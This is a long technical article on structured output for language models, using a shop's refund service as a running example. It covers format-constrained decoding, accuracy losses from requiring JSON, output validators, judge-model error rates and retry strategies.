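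Speed varied just as widely. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, Outlines took 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a typical schema in most collections, while Guidance took about a hundredth of a second or less. On function calls, Outlines and llama.cpp took about 30 milliseconds per token, roughly twice as long as generation without constraints.

These figures are nearly two years old, and the engines have changed since then. On the same schemas, XGrammar-2's optimisations cut the average preparation time from about 5 seconds to 5 milliseconds. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces JSON Schema support for all actively supported Gemini models, so the Gemini row is probably out of date.

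Structured decoding still does not work for every schema. *DConstrain* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens at several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Its compiler handled 81.4 percent of 5,754 schemas from JSONSchemaBench, and nearly three-quarters of the failures came from schema features it does not support. *ExtractBench* (2026) ran 210 extractions of data from long documents with and without the suppliers' structured-output tools. The tools lowered the share of valid results on these complex schemas. With a 369-field schema for company financial reports, no output was valid either way.

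### When the guarantee lapses

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that if an engine enforces a grammar exactly, every completed text belongs to the language the grammar defines. This theoretical guarantee does not cover whether the text will ever be completed or whether its content will be correct. In a real service, the supplier must also return the record rather than some other message.

OpenAI reported the practical benefit when it launched its feature in August 2024. Training alone got a new version of GPT-4o to match 93 percent of the complex schemas in the company's tests, and masking raised this to 100 percent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer structured decoding for whole replies and for the inputs of tool calls, but with different restrictions:

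| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except on fine-tuned models |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None; a field can allow null instead |
| Some size limits | 20 strict tools; 16 fields with alternative types | 5,000 fields; 10 levels of nesting; 1,000 listed values |
| Unsupported schema | Error | Error |
| Refusal | May not match the schema | Arrives in a separate field |
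| Output reaches the length limit | May be incomplete | May be incomplete |

The first row determines how the refund service can enforce its 500-dollar limit. With OpenAI, the mask can do it by blocking another digit after "51". With Anthropic, a schema that contains "maximum" causes an error unless a helper program removes the limit first, in which case the shop has to check the amount afterwards.

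An unsupported schema fails before the model generates anything. Anthropic also stops any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds. It keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use, so a service that sends the same schema all day rarely has to wait. If the shop adds a field, the next request will be slower because the schema has to be compiled again.

An output that reaches the length limit stops there, even in the middle of a record. If the record breaks off after `"amount":4`, a program that doesn't check whether it is complete could pay 4 dollars instead of 40. Streaming carries the same risk because a program receives the text while the model is still writing, so the payment program should wait for the complete record. OpenAI also has a weaker feature called JSON mode, which enforces JSON but no particular schema. OpenAI warns that if the prompt does not ask for JSON,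 the model may produce blank space until it reaches the limit. JSON permits blank space between its parts, so the mask does not block it.

If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the server still returns the code for success, so the program has to detect the refusal by checking a separate field that gives the reason generation stopped. Anthropic says that asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning in a schema field may itself trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The "reason" field in the refund record should therefore be safe if its description specifies a one-sentence explanation.

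Anthropic also makes an exception for capital letters in lists of permitted values. If a schema lists "Refund to card", the model might return "Refund To Card", with no error or warning. A program that looks for an exact match would fail to recognise the action, so Anthropic advises ignoring capitalisation when comparing values.

Even without any of these problems, a schema can cause a model to give a false answer. If a customer only asks when the shop opens, the record still needs an action and an amount. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. The refund service's prompt can tell it to return "escalate" with an amount of 0.

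A valid record can still contain wrong values, which is why *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the values separately from the schema. The shop could rule out some wrong values by generating a new schema for each order. Anthropic supports lists of permitted numbers, so the schema for the kettle could allow only 0 and 40 as the amount, though each new price would require a new compilation. This would prevent the service from refunding 400 dollars for the kettle, but it could still choose the wrong permitted amount, such as 40 dollars for a customer who broke the lid herself or 0 for one whose kettle arrived cracked.

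## Does requiring a form make the answers worse?

A model that has to answer in JSON sometimes gets a question wrong that it would have got right in free text. This loss of accuracy is called the format tax. Since 2024, researchers have reported effects ranging from small gains to losses of tens of percentage points. The results vary mainly because researchers changed other things along with the format, such as the wording of the prompt or the amount of text the model could write. Recent commercial models seem to lose little accuracy if the schema is short and they can reason before they answer.

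### The original dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three degrees of restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, the next only asked for a format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer freely and converted the answer afterwards. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning, while converting afterwards gave nearly the same results as free text. In classification, stricter formats sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a test of medical diagnosis, perhaps because the format limited the answers it could give.

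One of the largest drops in score was on a puzzle called Last Letter. The model has to join the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, scored about 70 percent in free text and under 10 percent in JSON mode.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops structured-decoding software, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt read the recorded prompts and found that the free-text prompt specified how to present the answer. The JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

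Kurt wrote a better JSON prompt and ran it on the same model with and without a mask. Accuracy on Last Letter was 73 percent without the mask and 77 percent with it. On a test of 150 questions, that is a difference of six answers, which is too few to show that masking helps but makes a loss of 60 points from masking very unlikely. Kurt's employer had a commercial interest in the result, but Nguyen, Silva and colleagues at Télécom Paris and Nokia also found faults in the original prompts. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), they point to instructions to pick one of "four" choices, followed by a list of seven.

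Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the decoding together, whereas Kurt changed only the decoding. The refund service needs both a prompt that describes the record and a mask that enforces it, so the shop needs to know how each one affects the quality of the answers.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee and colleagues separately measured how much worse answers get when a prompt asks for a format and when a mask also enforces it. The models answered each question in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a format, and then with the same kind of prompt plus a mask. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The required structure was simple, with one part for the reasoning and one for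 the answer.

The open-weight models averaged 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent with the format prompt, and 55.7 percent when the mask was added. Asking for a format therefore lowered the average by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered the average by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of six models, three subjects and four formats, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

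The losses were larger than average for mathematics in JSON. The prompt lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. The smallest model lost 12 points with the prompt alone and 23 with the mask. The mask may therefore make answers worse for a company that needs a small open-weight model to calculate inside a JSON record.

Answer length may explain why merely asking for a format matters. About 71 percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format changed their length the most, in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. The format prompt may therefore lead models to leave out steps they need, although this correlation cannot prove it.

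Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1 to 3 points higher on average with a format prompt than in free text, while the older GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points. A JSON mask did not lower the average of any of the three either, but an XML mask cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output probably covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

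### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku in mathematics, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a large one. On 100 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics collection, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent in free text and 52.5 percent in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent in both. Fan concludes that a format hurts models that are near the limit of what they can do, but not models with capacity to spare.

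The two studies used very different schemas. Fan's prompt was 1,774 characters long. It told the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, and check each step. Fan also limited each response to 2,048 tokens. Haiku reached that limit on 49 percent of its JSON answers, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Fan then repeated the test with higher limits:

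| Study | JSON schema | Limit for JSON answers, in tokens | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning and answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Fan | Long | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Fan | Long | 4,096 | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| Fan | Long | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |

Most of the 36-point loss therefore came from answers that hit the token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the gap is still about five problems out of 100. The long schema probably explains much of that gap, because Haiku scored 90.3 percent on Fan's problems with a short schema like Lee and colleagues', and 86.0 percent in free text in the same batch of tests.

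Difficulty probably contributes to the disagreement in combination with the other two causes. It cannot explain the disagreement alone, since the short schema did no harm on the same hard problems. On school arithmetic, Haiku scored 96 percent both in free text and with the long schema. Hard problems need more reasoning, which leaves less room for a long form.

Sonnet had more room because it wrote less. On the problems that both models solved in free text, it used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. But when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 percent, though its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan suspects that Anthropic changed how it serves the model. If so, a customer with a long schema could have lost about 30 points without changing anything.

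The results for GPT-4o mini are clearer evidence that the format itself lowers accuracy. None of its answers reached the limit, but the long schema still cut its accuracy from 62.3 to 34.3 percent. A prompt that asked for the same restatements and checks in ordinary prose gave 53.7 percent, so the extra work accounts for about 9 points of the loss and the format for about 19. But GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 competition problems, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Fan let Opus reason at length first, it scored 94.7 percent in JSON.

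The worst result came from forced function calling, a setting that makes the model reply by calling a function. GPT-4o mini scored 60 percent in free text but 10 percent with forced calling, because it wrote only the values to pass to the function and did no visible reasoning. When Fan made the function optional, the model used it for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 percent. The larger GPT-4o failed in a similar way, scoring 17 percent when the schema had only an answer field and 59 percent when a reasoning field came before the answer.

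### Business records

These tests mostly use mathematics and puzzles. Matveev's *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) is closer to the refund service. It tested 21 models on writing business records, including an order and an invoice, from details in the prompt. Constrained JSON produced slightly fewer correct records on the first attempt than a plain request for JSON (79 percent compared with 82 for the order, and 88 compared with 90 for the invoice).

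Individual models varied far more. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 75 percent with the constraint, while the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 fell from 92.5 to 35 percent. The benchmark has only four different records, so a consistent mistake on one of them moves a model's score by 25 points. It also required models only to copy and arrange information, whereas the refund service has to make a decision.

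### The no-harm theorem

The group from Télécom Paris and Nokia returned to the subject in October. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely. Keep the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and consider only the final answer. Suppose the correct answer has T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to all permitted tokens just before it writes token t. The mask divides the probability of each permitted token by Z_t, so for the whole answer:

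```
P(correct answer, masked) = P(correct answer, unmasked) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)
```

Each Z_t is a share of the total probability, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot lower the result. Suppose the correct answer has two tokens and an unmasked probability of 36 percent. If the permitted tokens have 80 percent of the probability at the first step and 90 percent at the second, the masked probability is 0.36 / (0.8 × 0.9), or 50 percent. If the model gives no probability to blocked tokens, the mask changes nothing.

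The proof assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. If the right response to a message is to send a new kettle and the schema has no such action, the model cannot answer correctly. A mismatch between the prompt and the schema can also lower accuracy. In one test, researchers prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

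The theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, so it doesn't rule out the distortion that masking can cause. Masking can still be much worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again.

The assumption of fixed reasoning fails when the model has to reason inside the format, because the mask then also affects the reasoning. A model's accuracy depends on how often it reasons soundly and how often it then writes the right answer, and the theorem covers only the second part. Suppose a model reasons soundly 80 percent of the time in free text and then writes the right answer 95 percent of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it is right 76 percent of the time. If JSON lowers sound reasoning to 70 percent, the model is right only 69 percent of the time, even if the mask raises the second figure to 99 percent. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is indeterminate when a constraint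 removes some good lines of reasoning and keeps others.

The scoring rules explain much of the remaining difference between the two groups. Lee and colleagues give credit for a right answer even if the record around it is malformed. Nguyen and colleagues count such an answer as wrong, which favours masking. Under their rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0 percent on school arithmetic when they asked for JSON without a mask, and 86.7 percent with one. Almost none of its unmasked output was plain JSON. Some models had put valid JSON inside Markdown formatting marks, which a few lines of code could remove. Masking makes that code unnecessary, but the higher score does not mean that the model's arithmetic improved by 87 points.

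### Ruling out impossible answers

A mask can correct some answers if it also excludes values that cannot be right. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 8B reason freely about the Last Letter task and then write its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced only the JSON format left accuracy at 53.6 percent. Also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy to 71.0 percent, the largest gain from this kind of rule in their experiments.

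In one case the model's reasoning had correctly found the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The four-letter rule made it write "oyaa". Some other gains came from answers where the rule only changed the formatting, such as turning "h e n e" into "hene". Stronger models made fewer slips and gained less. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, rose from 94.7 to 95.7 percent.

In the refund service, permitting only the amounts 0 and 40 could correct the same kind of slip, but not a wrong conclusion in the reasoning.

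### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the harm comes from reasoning inside a format, engineers can let the model finish its reasoning first. The simplest way is to make two calls, one to get a free-text answer and one to convert it to the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations of model, subject and format, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. However, two calls take longer than one and use about twice as many tokens.

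Models with a built-in reasoning phase can do the same in one call. Turning this phase on improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Part of the gain came from the extra reasoning itself, which also improved many free-text answers.

Fan prompted the models to solve the problem in prose and then write the JSON in the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54 to 82 percent (89 percent in free text), and GPT-4o mini's rose from 37 to 57 percent (60 percent in free text). The JSON was also much shorter than the original schema, so the change of order may not explain all of the improvement.

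In-Writing, the method from *Thinking Before Constraining*, lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switches on the mask to force it to write a valid record. An opening curly bracket works badly as the trigger, even though JSON objects start with one, because models also use curly brackets in mathematical working. When they did, the mask cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell by more than 30 percent. Nguyen and colleagues solved this by using the end-of-sequence token as the trigger, so that the mask starts only when the model would otherwise have stopped. The switch adds 5 to 20 tokens.

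Their later paper compares the three arrangements on Last Letter, with a mask on the answer in each case:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Switching in mid-generation | Second call for the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% | not tested |

Separating reasoning from formatting made a very large difference for Llama 3 and a small one for the newest models. Qwen3-8B did best when it reasoned inside JSON, so a company should compare the methods on its own model. Switching from reasoning to formatting mid-generation requires control of the decoding software, which a company that rents its model usually does not have. Such a company can get much the same effect from a hosted reasoning model, as long as the supplier applies the schema only to the final reply.

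A company that can retrain its model can also train it with the mask on, as in *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), so that it learns to choose good answers from the permitted ones. For each input, the model writes four valid candidates. A frozen copy of the original model scores them, so nobody has to supply correct answers. One score measures how likely the candidate is given the input, and the other measures how well the input could be reconstructed from the candidate, which penalises vague outputs that would fit almost any input. Training then makes the better candidates more likely.

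Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9.8 points higher with GrammarRL than with only a mask. The three tasks were translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Once trained, the model runs as fast as before. But at finding names, the 8-billion-parameter model without this training scored 85.7 by keeping several partial outputs and choosing the most likely, compared with 78.7 for GrammarRL. The experiments include no free-text baseline and no mathematics, so they don't show how much of the format tax this training removes. Tuccio and colleagues also note that a new grammar requires new training, which would be inconvenient for a team that often changes its schema.

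### What the refund service should do

The refund record has three short fields, and the decision needs only a few checks, such as comparing a delivery date with the 30-day limit. With a recent commercial model, the shop can expect to lose little accuracy by requiring JSON, so it should keep the mask.

The shop should change the order of the fields, however. The schema puts "action" before "reason", so unless the model has reasoned beforehand, the "reason" field can only justify a decision the model has already made. The shop can move "reason" to the front or use a model with a built-in reasoning phase. The built-in phase is better with Claude, which may refuse a request for step-by-step reasoning in a schema field.

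The shop should also set the output limit high enough for both the reasoning and the record. If it receives the decision through a function call, it should let the model reason before the call. The prompt should use the schema's exact names for the three actions.

To measure how much requiring a format lowers accuracy, the shop can run the same 500 graded messages three ways: in free text, with the format prompt, and with both the prompt and the mask. Suppose the format prompt turns 20 right decisions wrong and 8 wrong decisions right, a net loss of 2.4 points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. The shop could then try a shorter schema or a separate formatting step. If the loss appears only when the mask is on, the shop should check whether the schema blocks a correct answer.

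## What do output validators catch, and what do they let through?

An output validator checks a finished output, so it can use information that a mask cannot, such as the price of the kettle or the date of delivery. Validators that compare a record with a written rule or a stored fact are reliable within their scope. Where no rule or fact exists, companies often have a second model judge the output, and recent measurements show that these judges accept many wrong answers. After a rejection, the software can ask for another attempt, which fixes some errors. On messages the model cannot handle, however, retries mainly give wrong answers more chances to pass.

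### What acceptance establishes

| Validator | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is complete JSON | The "amount" field is missing |
| Schema check | Fields, types and limits fit the schema | The record refunds 400 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle |
| Business rules | The record obeys the rules the shop has written as code | The order belongs to another customer |
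| Comparison with stored data or text | The record agrees with what the shop has on file | The customer broke the lid herself |
| Executable tests | A program gives the right result in the tested cases | The program fails in an untested case |
| Proof checker | A program has a stated property for every input covered | Nobody stated the property that matters |
| Second model as judge | Another model rated the output acceptable | Anything, at some rate |

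Structured decoding prevents most parsing errors, but the parser still catches a record cut off at the length limit. The schema check catches violations of any rule the mask did not enforce, such as the 500-dollar maximum.

Business rules are a few lines of ordinary code:

```
if the action is "deny" or "escalate", the amount must be 0
if the action is "refund", the amount must be above 0 and no more than the order's price
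if the action is "refund", the message must have come within 30 days of delivery
```

The second rule stops the 400-dollar refund, and the third stops the refund for the teapot that a customer reported after 45 days. But if the model wrongly denies a refund for the cracked kettle, the record has an amount of 0 and satisfies all three rules.

The shop can also look up whether order 5518 exists, whether it belongs to the sender and whether the shop has already refunded it. To check the record against the customer's message, the shop can add a field where the model must quote her words about the damage, then search the message for that exact text. This catches invented damage but not a misreading, because the words "cracked lid" also appear in "I dropped it and now it has a cracked lid".

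Executable tests suit outputs that are programs. If a model wrote the shop's code for partial refunds, the shop could run the code on orders with known answers and reject it if any result didn't match. The tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and the same is true of code that refunds the wrong amount.

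### Proof checkers

A proof checker can cover every case at once. Someone states a property that a program should have, a person or a model writes a proof of it in a formal language, and the checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Checkers can also handle very long proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

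In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The work started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team rewrote the expected outcome of each test as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote proofs, which a checker called Rocq verified. The proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

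That guarantee is much stronger than any number of passed tests, but it holds only for a model of the computer with one thread, a fixed memory budget, a particular type of processor and a simplified Linux. A library that returned a wrong total without crashing or failing an assertion would also satisfy the property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

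The shop could use a proof to show that its payment code never pays more than the price of an order, whatever record it receives, but no proof can show that a kettle arrived cracked.

### How often judge models are wrong

Some refund decisions depend on questions that neither a rule nor a database can settle, such as whether "it never really worked properly" describes damage on arrival. The shop could use a second model, called a judge, to read the message and the record and then accept or reject the record.

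Two rates describe any validator: the share of right outputs it accepts, s, and the share of wrong outputs it accepts, f. A single accuracy figure can be misleading, because if 90 percent of outputs are right, a validator that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but catches no errors.

Iyengar (2026) calculated in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that eight judge models accepted, on average, 93.1 percent of the right answers and 50.7 percent of the wrong ones on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The judges and the model that wrote the answers were all older models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models on picking the better of two answers, where guessing would score 50 percent. They averaged 89 percent on RewardBench, a general test for judges, but only 68 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. A judge's score on one kind of question therefore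 doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

Judges often err towards acceptance. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of errors were wrong answers accepted rather than right answers rejected. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. One of them, Fanar, missed at least fourteen violations for every false alarm until the prompt included examples. Another judge had the opposite tendency, so the shop cannot know which way a judge errs without measuring it.

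The closest case to the refund service is a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's automatic quality gate with a full human review of test conversations. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another.

Most of the fault lay in the software around the judge. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice". One group of these notes covered customers who mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The gate ignored the judge's scores and notes, and failed a conversation only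 if the agent hung or broke a hard-coded rule. The study covers one company and small batches, but other teams could easily make the same mistake. If the refund service uses a judge, a rejection has to stop the payment, and the judge's form needs a category for each kind of error the shop cares about.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of its six frontier judges on RewardBench. By a standard formula, those six are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent judges. Judges from different companies were almost as closely correlated as judges from the same one. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence, although the open-weight judges may be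 less accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three other judges repeated 55.8 percent of 92 wrong verdicts that one judge gave on medical answers, about twice the rate expected by chance.

A majority vote can let through more wrong answers than a single verdict. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a larger proportional rise than for right answers. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

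To estimate s and f for its own judge, the shop needs a set of records that staff have already graded. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes running the judge on this set and counting its verdicts separately for right and wrong outputs. Wrong outputs are usually scarce, which makes the estimate of f imprecise. If the judge accepts 10 of 50 wrong outputs, the best estimate of f is 20 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percent.

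### Sending the error back

When a validator rejects an output, the software can discard it and ask again, or it can add the error message to the next request. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, compared both methods with the suppliers' structured decoding on the schemas in JSONSchemaBench, allowing up to five retries.

| Model and method | Valid at first | Valid in the end | Time |
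|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, structured decoding | 50.2% | – | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, plain retries | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, retries with error messages | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured decoding | 77.9% | – | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain retries | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retries with error messages | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Validation had most of its advantage over structured decoding before any retry, because a validator can also check the schema features that structured decoding does not support. The abstract of *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that the approach usually adds one to three seconds per schema.

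Error messages helped mainly with difficult schemas. On the hardest group, they raised the final share of GPT-5 nano's outputs that fitted the schema from 86.6 to 92.1 percent, but on several easier groups they made no difference. For function calls, which resemble the refund record, structured decoding already reached 97 percent, and retries with error messages reached 98.8 percent. The shop can use both, applying a mask during generation and checking the output against the full schema afterwards. The experiment measured only whether the output fitted the schema, not whether the values were right.

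GPT-5 nano evidently fails on some schemas nearly every time. About 6 percent of schemas were still unsolved after five retries. If each attempt had an independent 14 percent chance of failing, fewer than one in 100,000 would have been.

### What retrying does to accuracy

A schema check never accepts a record that breaks the schema, so retrying against it is safe as far as the format is concerned. Retrying against a fallible validator is riskier. Suppose the model decides 80 percent of messages correctly, and a judge accepts 95 percent of right records and 20 percent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 records, 800 are right and the judge accepts 760 of them. It also accepts 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Accepted records are therefore right 760 times in 800, or 95 percent of the time. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right:

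```
P(right, given accepted) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)
```

With the rates from Iyengar's mathematics data, s = 0.931 and f = 0.507, the result is only 88 percent.

If p is the same for every message, a retry simply repeats the same draw, and a record accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Let A be the chance that the judge accepts an attempt, which is the denominator of the formula above. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is then:

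```
P(right answer within N attempts) = (p × s / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)
```

In the example, this is 76 percent for one attempt and 94 percent for three. It approaches 95 percent but never exceeds it.

Real messages differ in difficulty. When the model always gets a message wrong, each attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong record. If f is 20 percent, the chance that a wrong record gets through is 20 percent after one attempt, 49 percent after three and 89 percent after ten. The table compares two shops whose models are both right 80 percent of the time. In the first, every message is equally hard. In the second, the model always gets 800 of the 1,000 messages right and always gets the other 200 wrong.

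| Attempts allowed | Equally hard: right, wrong, no record accepted | 800 easy, 200 impossible: right, wrong, no record accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760, 40, 200 | 760, 40, 200 |
| 3 | 942, 50, 8 | 800, 98, 102 |
| 10 | 950, 50, 0 | 800, 179, 21 |

In the second shop, the accuracy of accepted records falls from 95 percent with one attempt to 89 percent with three and 82 percent with ten.

These figures assume a new chance of error on each attempt, for example because the model words its mistake differently each time. If the model repeats a rejected record exactly, a rule written in code will reject it again.

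### Evidence on imperfect validators

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming. They used HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, with its original tests as the validator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Each model could try each task up to 200 times. A correct program earned one point, a faulty program that passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points, and giving up scored zero.

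When a faulty program carried a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the experiment did not penalize computing time. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The share of faulty programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and only the hard ones remained. For some models the share rose gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. All of these models are now old, and the original tests never rejected a correct program.

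Iyengar's data confirm that the problems vary widely in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves a mathematics problem in 27 percent of attempts on average. Ten attempts produce at least one right answer 61 percent of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, the figure would be 96 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues measure how many accepted programs are wrong, and find a higher share for weaker models. Iyengar measures how many wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests, and finds a higher share for stronger models, 31 percent for GPT-4o and 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both results can hold at once. Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 programs right. If 31 percent of its 100 wrong programs pass, about 3 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model gets 100 right and 1.5 percent of its 900 wrong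 programs pass, about 12 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. The stronger model is still the better choice, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch, so a team that upgrades its model should measure again how often wrong programs pass its tests.

### After a rejection

When a record is rejected, the shop can try again, fall back on a safe default or pass the message to a clerk. Both shops in the table start with 200 rejected records. If every message is equally hard, the judge accepts 152 right records and 8 wrong ones after a second attempt. If the difficulty is concentrated in 200 messages, it accepts 38 right records and 32 wrong ones.

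Suppose a clerk's review costs 3 dollars and always gives the right answer, and a wrong record costs the shop 40 dollars. In the first case, the retry saves 480 dollars on 160 reviews, and its errors cost 320 dollars. In the second, it saves 210 dollars on reviews, and its errors cost 1,280 dollars. The results of the first attempt look the same in both cases, so the shop has to grade some of the records accepted on the second attempt to tell which case it is in.

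The right response to a rejection also depends on the reason for it. The software should retry an incomplete record with a higher length limit, but it should usually send a record that fails a business rule to a clerk. If the model proposes a refund of 400 dollars and the software sends back the error that this exceeds the price of the order, the model may change the amount to 40. That passes the rule, so the shop will miss the mistake if the right decision was to deny the refund.

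The service can return "escalate" with an amount of 0 as its default. "Deny" would also keep the money safe, but it would refuse customers because of a software fault. Some systems switch to a cheaper model when the main one fails or costs too much. Vinay warns that such fallbacks lower accuracy without triggering any alert, so the shop should log every switch and grade those records separately.

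Clerks miss errors too. When two reviewers independently checked 80 of the coffee brand's conversations, one reported 15 defects and the other 9. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A clerk should therefore see the customer's message and the order details, since the model's one-sentence reason may sound convincing even when it is wrong.

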